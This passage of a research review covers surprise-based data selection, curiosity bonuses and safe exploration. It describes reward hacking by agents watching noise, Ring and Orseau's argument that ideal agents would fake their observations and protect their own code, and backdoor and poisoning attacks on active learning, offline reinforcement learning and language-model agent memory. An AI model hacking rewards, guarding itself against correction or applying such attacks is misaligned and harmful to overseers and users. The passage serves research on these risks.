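the dot product of the gradient on the target and the gradient on the document. If the target's gradient is (1, 0), a document with gradient (0.5, 0) has a utility of 0.5, and one with gradient (0, 5) has a utility of zero. Ranking by gradient size would put the useless document first.

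A simple linear model predicts each document's utility from a numerical summary of it, which avoids calculating a gradient for every candidate. The linear model learns from the documents the language model has just trained on, whose gradients are already available. This adds about 5.6% to the computation. Language models of 124 million and 720 million parameters trained this way beat models trained on random documents or on documents chosen by earlier selection methods. But when the pool of candidates was only two or four times the size of each batch, ranking documents by their similarity to the target, which ignores what the language model has learned, worked about as well.

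### Questions the model cannot learn to answer

RHO-LOSS needs the correct label to calculate a loss, so it cannot help decide which examples are worth labelling. Active learning addresses this by having a model pick unlabelled examples for people to label. Most methods pick examples for which the model's predictions are uncertain.

Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested eight active learning methods on questions about photographs, using five models and four datasets. None consistently beat choosing examples at random. For 25% to 30% of the examples, the models gave the correct answer a low probability throughout training, and the active learning methods selected these examples first. Some required reading a word on a car, and others required outside knowledge to interpret a symbol.

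Most of these questions, unlike a mislabelled photograph, have a correct answer, and a model that could read would learn from them. The models in this study could not read, so the questions were as useless to them as noise. One of the eight methods estimates information gain from the disagreement between versions of a network. This should protect it from pure randomness, but it also selected these questions.

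When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half the examples, mainly the unlearnable ones, active learning became two to three times as efficient as random choice. This supports their explanation, but unlearnable examples made up at most 30% of the pool, so the filter must also have removed many others, and their removal may explain part of the gain. The filter also required a model trained on all the labels, so it is useful for diagnosing the problem but not for solving it in practice.

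### Common and rare groups

The same skew helps when the rare examples are correctly labelled and the model will need them later. Schaul and colleagues removed 99% of the training examples of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, but left the test set balanced. These digits then made up about 1% of the training data, the same share as the wrong labels in the earlier example. If the losses were again 5 for these digits and 0.1 for the rest, a sampler would draw these digits a third of the time.

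In Schaul and colleagues' experiment, prioritised sampling made fewer errors than uniform sampling on the balanced test. It did nearly as well as a network trained with its errors on the rare digits multiplied by 100 to make up for the missing examples. They used no importance weights, which would have restored the imbalance in the training data and removed much of the benefit. The experiment was preliminary, with three random starts on a dataset that has very few wrong labels.

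RHO-LOSS can undersample rare classes. Mindermann and colleagues built a dataset in which 20 of 100 classes supplied 80% of the images. RHO-LOSS selected somewhat fewer images from the rare classes than random sampling did, while selecting by loss or gradient size picked more. The holdout set also contained few images of the rare classes, so the holdout model predicted them badly and RHO-LOSS treated much of their loss as impossible to remove.

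For example, a rare image with a loss of 4 under the current model and 3.5 under the holdout model scores 0.5, while a common one with losses of 1.5 and 0.4 scores 1.1. If a balanced holdout set reduced the rare image's holdout loss to 0.8, its score would rise to 3.2, putting it first. Mindermann and colleagues propose using an unbiased holdout set for this reason, and say that the effect on minority groups of people could be good or bad. Their test measured which images the methods selected, so it gives only indirect evidence about accuracy on each class.

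### Distorted probabilities

Favouring surprising observations can make a model poorly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match how often events happen. Suppose an event happens 10% of the time, and a sampler draws past observations in proportion to their surprisal, without importance weights. If the model starts with the correct probability, the event has a surprisal of 3.3 bits and its absence 0.15 bits, so the event initially makes up 71% of the draws. Training on these draws raises the model's estimate, which makes the event less surprising, until the estimate settles at about 29%. If the sampler always chose the more surprising outcome, the estimate would settle at 50%.

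Accuracy on a yes-or-no question would not reveal the first error, because 10% and 29% both lead to the answer "no". The error matters when someone uses the probability itself, for instance to decide whether to insure against a risk.

Calibration is easy to restore when the skew is known and fixed. If a sampler draws one class r times as often as another, it multiplies the odds of that class by r, and dividing the model's odds by r corrects them. Weights based on surprise differ between examples and change during training, so there is no single r to divide by. In the same one-event example, RHO-LOSS would pull the estimate towards the holdout model's probability. This is good if the holdout model is well calibrated, but a small, inaccurate one could pass on its errors.

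### Tools that search for surprising findings

Selection also matters when a system decides what to investigate. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Allen Institute for AI that searches datasets without a research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it and interprets the result. The program queries the model up to 30 times about whether the hypothesis is true before the test, and again after showing it the result. The reward is based on the result's Bayesian surprise, which counts only if the model's average belief in the hypothesis reaches or crosses 0.5.

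If six of 30 answers are "true" before the test and all 30 are afterwards, the average belief, which still counts the earlier answers, rises from 0.22 to 0.60. The program then explores further around hypotheses that produced surprises. With 500 hypotheses per dataset, it found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. People with advanced science degrees were also surprised by 67% of its surprises, compared with 11% to 21% of the hypotheses found with three other rewards.

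A finding can surprise both the model and experts because it is false. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) considers a system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight. Suppose each test detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 5% of the time.

| | Half the hypotheses are true | One in twenty is true |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses | 1,000 | 100 |
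| Correct positive results | 800 | 80 |
| False positive results | 50 | 95 |
| Share of positive results that are true | 94% | 46% |

If the model's beliefs are better than guesses, searching for hypotheses it wrongly considers unlikely moves the results towards the right-hand column. Surprising negative results are no more reliable. If 19 in 20 hypotheses are true, the tests miss 380 real effects and correctly reject 95 false hypotheses, so only 20% of negative results are correct. This matters for AutoDiscovery because more of its surprises were shifts from belief to disbelief than the reverse.

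In the right-hand column, testing the positive results again on new data would raise the share that are true from 46% to 93%, because 64 of the 80 real effects would pass a second test but only about 5 of the 95 false ones would. Repeating the analysis on the same data would not help, because the chance patterns that caused the false results would still be there.

AutoDiscovery's checks mostly concern whether the program ran the right test. One agent reviews whether the code followed the plan, and can send a failed experiment back for revision. Members of the research team examined 175 experiments on one dataset and judged 98.6% of the designs valid and 98.0% of the implementations faithful. But a correctly run test can still give a false positive. Agarwal and colleagues also acknowledge that language models sometimes invent variables missing from the data, which could lead to spurious findings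 without human oversight.

Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026) announced a public version that shows users the statistics and code behind each result and leaves much of the checking to them. By late May, users had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses. Several social science findings appeared in a peer-reviewed paper after independent verification.

A system can also adjust its standard of evidence as it goes. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor* builds on LORD, a method that keeps the expected share of false findings below a chosen level by setting the threshold for each new test according to recent discoveries. This guarantee fails if the software breaks the method's assumptions, so the paper identifies four conditions the software must meet and gives a computer-checked proof that they are sufficient.

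Even true findings may not be new. AutoDiscovery originally compared each result with the language model's initial beliefs and ignored earlier test results, so closely related findings could all count as surprises. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed some of these surprises and found that earlier findings already pointed to 13 of 44 in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science. When the program showed the model the 25 most similar earlier results before asking for its belief, the number of surprises fell by about 37%.

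Using the updated beliefs in the reward did not make the search more productive. The researchers had to change how the search picked hypotheses, so that it skipped those that earlier results helped to predict and favoured those least like previous ones. This raised the number of surprises under the updated beliefs by 31%.

*StatefulDiscovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) compared its own system with AutoDiscovery and a plain coding agent on 40 datasets, using a language model to grade findings from 1 to 5. AutoDiscovery's claims scored lower than the plain agent's for how well the evidence supported them (3.70 against 4.22), but slightly higher for how much they added to a basic analysis (2.59 against 2.47). Only 9.3% of AutoDiscovery's claims scored at least 4 on both measures, compared with 12.3% for the plain agent and 24.5% for the paper's own system, which tests each hypothesis against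 alternatives and possible errors in the data. The comparison gave each system only 40 code runs per dataset, far fewer than AutoDiscovery's usual budget, and AutoDiscovery's support score ranged from 3.35 on biology datasets to 4.42 on one of the other two collections.

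## How surprise signals are exploited, and when seeking the unknown does harm

The distortions described so far are accidents. An agent can also seek surprise that teaches it nothing, and outsiders can plant surprising data to steer what it learns. Even an agent that finds something new may do harm it cannot undo.

### Watching noise as reward hacking

Designers add a curiosity bonus because unfamiliar experience often helps an agent earn more task reward later. Training pushes the agent to maximise the sum of the bonus and the task reward. If a screen of static yields more bonus than the task yields reward, the agent gets the highest total by watching the static and ignoring the task. This is reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward formula while doing badly at what the designer wanted.

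*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) sets out what a bonus ought to measure. It treats the agent's whole history h, everything the agent has observed so far, as part of its state. The value of being in a place with a certain history has two parts. The value of opportunity is the reward an ideal learner could expect from that place with only its initial beliefs. The value of information is how much more reward it could expect because of what it has since observed. An hour of static makes the history longer but doesn't help the agent get more reward, so its value of information is zero, although its prediction error is high. A bonus for information gain gives no reward for static, but it can still mislead an agent in a world full of facts that are learnable but useless.

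Their remedy is to pay the agent for changes in a score. Let Φ(h) be a number that summarises how good a history is, such as how much the agent has learned. The bonus for a step that turns history h into h′ is

b = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h)

This extends the exception described earlier, in which Φ depended only on the current state. In the discounted sum over N steps, the intermediate terms again cancel:

total bonus = γᴺΦ(final history) − Φ(initial history)

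Suppose γ is 0.95 and Φ is the agent's accuracy score on a fixed set of test transitions, currently 0.6. If exploring a room raises the score to 0.8, the bonus is 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.16. If the agent watches static, the score stays at 0.6 and the bonus is 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.03 at every step, whereas an ordinary prediction-error bonus would reward each step.

The final score could still favour one policy over another, so Lidayan and colleagues also require that Φ never falls and has an upper limit. Its increases then eventually become negligible, and all policies finish an episode with nearly the same score. They prove that, for any chosen margin, there is a point in training after which the policy with the highest total reward is within that margin of the best possible task reward.

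Φ must meet both conditions. Prediction error cannot serve as Φ because it rises when the agent faces the television and falls when it looks away, so a policy could gain by ending each episode in front of the screen. The number of different pictures the agent has seen never falls, but it cannot serve as Φ either, because a television with an endless supply of pictures would raise it forever.

Lidayan and colleagues demonstrated this in a row of eight states with a reward at the far end and a "television" near the start. The television was an action that moved the agent at random between two states. With a large enough prediction-error bonus, the agent reliably settled on watching the television and collected almost no task reward. With a bonus based on changes in potential, it found the reward sooner than an agent with no bonus and kept collecting it. The design helped, though, because one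 part of the potential was a novelty score that rose towards the reward. The researchers set it by hand to 0 at the start, 1 in the next three states and 3 in the last four. The other part, based on prediction accuracy, also sped up learning when used alone.

The same thing can happen without any noise. In a MountainCar experiment, where every step cost a point until the car reached a flag, the agent also received a bonus for the car's distance from the valley floor. It learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it would have ended the bonuses. Using the current distance as a potential removed the problem but did not speed up learning. Using the greatest distance so far removed the problem and also sped up learning.

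The guarantee covers only the final policy, so it doesn't limit the time wasted or the damage done during training. The bonus also fades as Φ approaches its limit, so Lidayan and colleagues suggest changing the test transitions from time to time to keep the agent exploring.

### Agents that could deceive their own senses

A more capable agent might not need a television, because it could alter its own sensors. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box", a device that rewrites an agent's observations before they reach it, using a program the agent chooses. They ask which of four ideal agents, all with unlimited computing power, would use the box.

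A reward-seeking agent would set its observed reward to the maximum of 1 at every step. They argue that it would start doing so when it believes the box exists with probability greater than 1/(2 − r), if not sooner, where r is the average reward it expects without the box. For r = 0.5, the threshold is 67%.

A goal-seeking agent judges success by what it observes, so if it could control its observations, it would fake the ones that count as success. Each extra step halves the value of reaching the goal. If faking success takes 3 steps and real success takes 10, trying to fake it is worth as much as a certain real success even when the attempt has only a 2⁻⁷ (about 0.8%) chance of working. A prediction-seeking agent would feed itself a sequence it can predict perfectly.

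The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Output from a program it wrote can confirm that the box exists, but doesn't rule out any possibilities for the world behind it. Ring and Orseau therefore argue that this agent would not use the box consistently.

Ring and Orseau call these results statements and arguments, not theorems and proofs. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) agrees that the arguments about the other three agents are not complete proofs, despite their formal style. The argument about the knowledge-seeking agent applies to a version that already knows its environment, and Ring and Orseau only expect a learning version to behave similarly.

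It also depends on the box being unable to produce randomness, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states. Ring and Orseau's agent picks actions that maximise the entropy of its observations, and they assume a world without randomness, where entropy and information coincide. If the box could generate random observations, this agent would have a reason to replace its real observations with noise, much as the entropy-seeking agents in *AIXIjs* stopped exploring to watch a source of noise. An agent that maximises information gain would have no such reason, because random output from the box would not change its beliefs about the world.

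Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box already has all the reward it can get, so it only has to protect its own code. They argue that it would behave like an agent that aims only to survive. The knowledge-seeking agent would also protect itself, because it must keep functioning to learn, but survival alone would not achieve its goal.

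### When other people supply the surprise

Suppose an attacker controls 0.5% of a dataset and makes each planted item 50 times as likely to be drawn as an ordinary one. The planted items then make up

0.005 × 50 / (0.005 × 50 + 0.995) = 20%

of the draws. The arithmetic is the same as for accidental label errors, except that an attacker can design items to rank highly.

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, tested this directly in active learning with images. They used a backdoor attack, which leaves the trained model working normally unless an image contains a hidden pattern, in which case the model gives an answer the attacker chose. They added the pattern to 0.5% of the unlabelled images and adjusted those images so that the model would be uncertain about them. The images still looked normal and received correct labels. The model then chose a tenth of the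 pool for labelling over ten rounds. The table shows results for CIFAR-10.

| How the model chose images | Planted images selected | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Smallest gap between its top two answers | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Highest entropy | 89.4% | 43.7% |
| Lowest confidence in its top answer | 95.8% | 48.2% |

Choosing images by entropy led the model to train on about ten times as many planted images as choosing at random. When Zhi and colleagues forced the model to train on every planted image from the first round, the attack succeeded 46.0% of the time. Choosing by entropy or lowest confidence gave the attacker about as much influence as this, and the rule based on the top two answers gave less. With other settings, success reached 94%. Accuracy on ordinary images did not change noticeably, so routine testing would not have revealed the attack.

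An important weakness of the attack is that the attacker needs a copy of the victim's model to find out what would confuse it. When Zhi and colleagues designed the images using a different network, or even the same network with a different random start, the planted images did no better than under random selection. Keeping a model's parameters private therefore gives some protection, but this defence isn't available for models whose parameters are already public.

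They suggest detecting anomalies and mixing selection rules, but tested neither. Mixing rules looks promising because images tuned for high entropy were much less effective against the rule based on the top two answers. Subtracting a holdout model's loss, which filters out wrong labels, might not help because the labels on these images are correct.

The earlier *Adversarial Learning* (2017) found less lasting damage. Planted examples lowered the accuracy of a model that always chose the examples it was most uncertain about, but only for about the first 15 choices. Later examples, once labelled correctly, may even have helped the model refine the boundary between classes. The planted examples carried no backdoor, so they could do harm only by distorting that boundary. A model using another selection rule was almost unaffected by them, but it chose too many examples from one class.

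#### Replay and stored experience

Evidence about prioritised replay is less direct. In *CS-GBA*, Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) attacked offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot test what it learns by acting. To create a backdoor, they altered either a random 5% of the transitions in data from simulated robots or the 5% with the largest TD errors. The table shows the robots' scores. The trigger appeared every ten steps, and lower scores under it mean a stronger attack.

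| Robot | Random 5% altered, with trigger | Largest errors altered, with trigger | Largest errors altered, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,972 | 452 | 3,430 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,310 | 2,873 | 4,726 |
| Hopper | 1,031 | 33 | 1,941 |

The attack worked here even though its target, CQL, is an algorithm that lowers its value estimates for actions unlike those in its data. The difference was much smaller when the trigger appeared every 20 steps (3,166 against 3,290 on Walker2d). Zhao and colleagues also do not report how much results varied between runs.

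They picked high-error transitions because of the reasoning behind prioritised replay, but they did not test an agent that uses it. The experiment shows that these transitions are good places to hide a backdoor. Prioritised sampling could plausibly strengthen the attack, because an altered transition that contradicts the rest of the data should keep a large error and be sampled often. However, full importance weights would cancel the extra influence, and altering a transition also changes its TD error, so it might not stay near the top of the ranking.

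Reinforcement learning is vulnerable to corrupted training data even when agents have no preference for surprise. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) made agents learn bad policies by corrupting the rewards on a small fraction of steps, without knowing which algorithm the agents used. The algorithms they attacked included DQN and SAC, which both learn from replay buffers. In *Execute Order 66* (Foley, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022), tiny changes to a small fraction of training observations made agents misbehave only in chosen situations in two Atari games.

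Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker who can alter both rewards and actions can steer any algorithm that learns at the best possible rate towards any policy. The total interference needed grows as √T over T steps, so the share needed per step shrinks as training gets longer. When rewards are bounded, altering only rewards or only actions does not guarantee success.

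#### Planted memories

The danger of selecting a language-model agent's memories by surprise is again inferred from how such systems work. A memory that keeps the most surprising remarks will tend to keep one that contradicts its existing notes, such as a false notice that a supplier has moved. Anyone who can send the agent text can write such a remark, probably without needing a copy of the model, so this attack is easier than finding images that confuse one particular network.

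Requiring items to be learnable, as Sun and colleagues do, would not reliably keep such remarks out. A false statement about an unfamiliar subject is surprising before the memory stores it and predictable afterwards, just like a true one. Limiting how much of the memory each sender can fill, similar to SuRe's quota for each task, should reduce the damage. A complete record of past conversations should also reduce it by letting the agent trace a false belief back to its source. Neither measure would help the agent tell whether a remark is true, so it should decide separately whether to store a remark and whether to believe it.

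### A theorem about curiosity and destruction

Exploration can still be harmful when an agent has reliable data and a sound measure of information, because the agent may have to do something dangerous to find out what happens. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can reach any state from any other.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop that assumption. They study asymptotically optimal agents. In every environment a computer could simulate, such an agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best achievable from its current position. Even an agent that has fallen into a trap meets this standard, because no agent could do better from inside the trap.

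The theorem also assumes "No Heaven", meaning that no course of action in the true environment leads towards near-maximal reward forever. Under these conditions, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible if, from some time onwards, the agent has no recurring, recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than some fixed probability.

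The proof first shows that such an agent must try everything, over and over:

1. Suppose the agent keeps getting the chance to do something but stops after trying it n times.
2. Imagine a second environment identical to the real one, except that trying it once more brings maximum reward forever.
3. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it would also stop in the second one, and would miss the maximum reward every time the chance came round.
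4. It would then not be optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the assumption that it is optimal in all of them.

Suppose an agent keeps trying something that has at least a 1% chance of destroying it each time. Its chance of surviving 100 tries is at most 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is at most 0.004%. With unlimited tries, the chance falls to zero. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out.

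Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe an agent that can no longer reach its own destruction as "incapacitated", since an agent acting freely in the real world would normally have ways to destroy itself. This is an interpretation, because the theorem would also hold if the hazard disappeared. But the theorem also covers events other than the agent's destruction, such as irreversible harm to people, which the agent would either cause or lose the ability to cause.

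The result applies to three well-known theoretical agents, even without the No Heaven assumption. Two of them, BayesExp and Inq, explore according to expected information gain. This keeps an agent from fixating on random noise, such as static, but doesn't protect it from dangers it hasn't experienced, such as falling off a cliff.

The theorem does not apply to every curious agent, because practical agents have no guarantee of optimality in all computable environments, and many stop exploring when their bonuses run out. It also does not apply to AIXI, an ideal agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. For agents it does cover, the theorem does not limit how soon disaster comes.

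Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a safe action that always pays 0.5 and a risky one that either always pays 0 or pays 1 from some unknown time onwards. At the start, trying the risky action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the risky action will never pay rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent should stop, although it might be giving up the higher payoff.

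An agent that gives up on asymptotic optimality still faces the underlying dilemma. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call it "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without outside information, no algorithm can guarantee the right choice.

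### Safer ways to explore

Developers of self-driving cars use simulators because an agent can make fatal mistakes in them without real consequences. This approach depends on the simulator's accuracy. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet situations in the real world that its training did not include, and simulated practice does not guarantee safety in those situations.

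Designers can also restrict exploration, for example to actions that the agent can probably reverse, or that probably lead to states similar to those it already knows. The agent then misses anything it can reach only through an irreversible action, however valuable. It also needs to know which actions are reversible before trying them, and a mistake could be fatal. Other methods give the agent a complete list of dangerous actions, which works only if somebody can identify them all.

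#### Asking a mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, such as a human expert. It is more likely to do so when it expects to gain more information from watching. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of handing over control falls to zero.

They tested an approximation of Mentee on a grid of 100 squares, where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee scored higher than the mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

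Mentee gives up the guarantee of finding the best policy. Its exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and it can still destroy itself while acting alone if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show how much depends on that generalisation. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so even a 99.9% chance per round leaves only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. They prove that, in general, an agent either keeps asking for help forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's behaviour comes from a family of policies simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic.

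The 2025 paper extends this positive result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in worlds with irreversible actions, unlimited states and no resets. Its agent measures how far the current state is from those it knows, and asks a mentor for help when the distance is large. A curiosity bonus would instead draw the agent toward novel states. Over time, both the agent's average shortfall from the mentor's reward and the share of steps on which it asks for help approach zero.

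The guarantee requires a measure of similarity under which lessons from one state carry over to nearby ones. It also weakens quickly as the number of dimensions needed to describe a state, n, increases. The bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, halving the bound on the average shortfall per step takes 16 times as many steps in one dimension and about 4 million times as many in ten. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the proof shows that safe learning is possible in principle but does not yet provide a practical method.

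#### Pessimism

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the agent itself cautious. A 95% pessimistic agent starts with its most probable model of the world and adds the next most probable until their combined probability reaches 95%. It then picks the policy whose worst result among those models is best.

Suppose the agent has three models, with probabilities of 70%, 27% and 3%. A new action is worth 0.9, 0.1 and 0 under them, and a familiar one is worth 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. An agent that maximises expected value picks the new action (0.66 against 0.57). The pessimistic agent considers only the first two models and picks the familiar action, because its worst case is 0.5 and the new action's is 0.1. A 60% pessimistic agent would consider only the first model and pick the new action.

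Because such an agent rarely explores, it also has a mentor, whom it consults less and less often. Cohen and Hutter prove that its performance at least approaches the mentor's. They also prove that designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that, with high probability, it will never cause an event that has not happened before. This safety guarantee is stronger than Mentee's. It holds for any event in a broad class chosen in advance, and the designers do not have to specify which events they fear.

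The rule would make the agent as reluctant to cause an unprecedented success as an unprecedented disaster. If the mentor causes a harmful event once, the guarantee no longer covers that event. The exact calculation is also intractable in general, and Cohen and Hutter can only hope that practical approximations would keep its protection.
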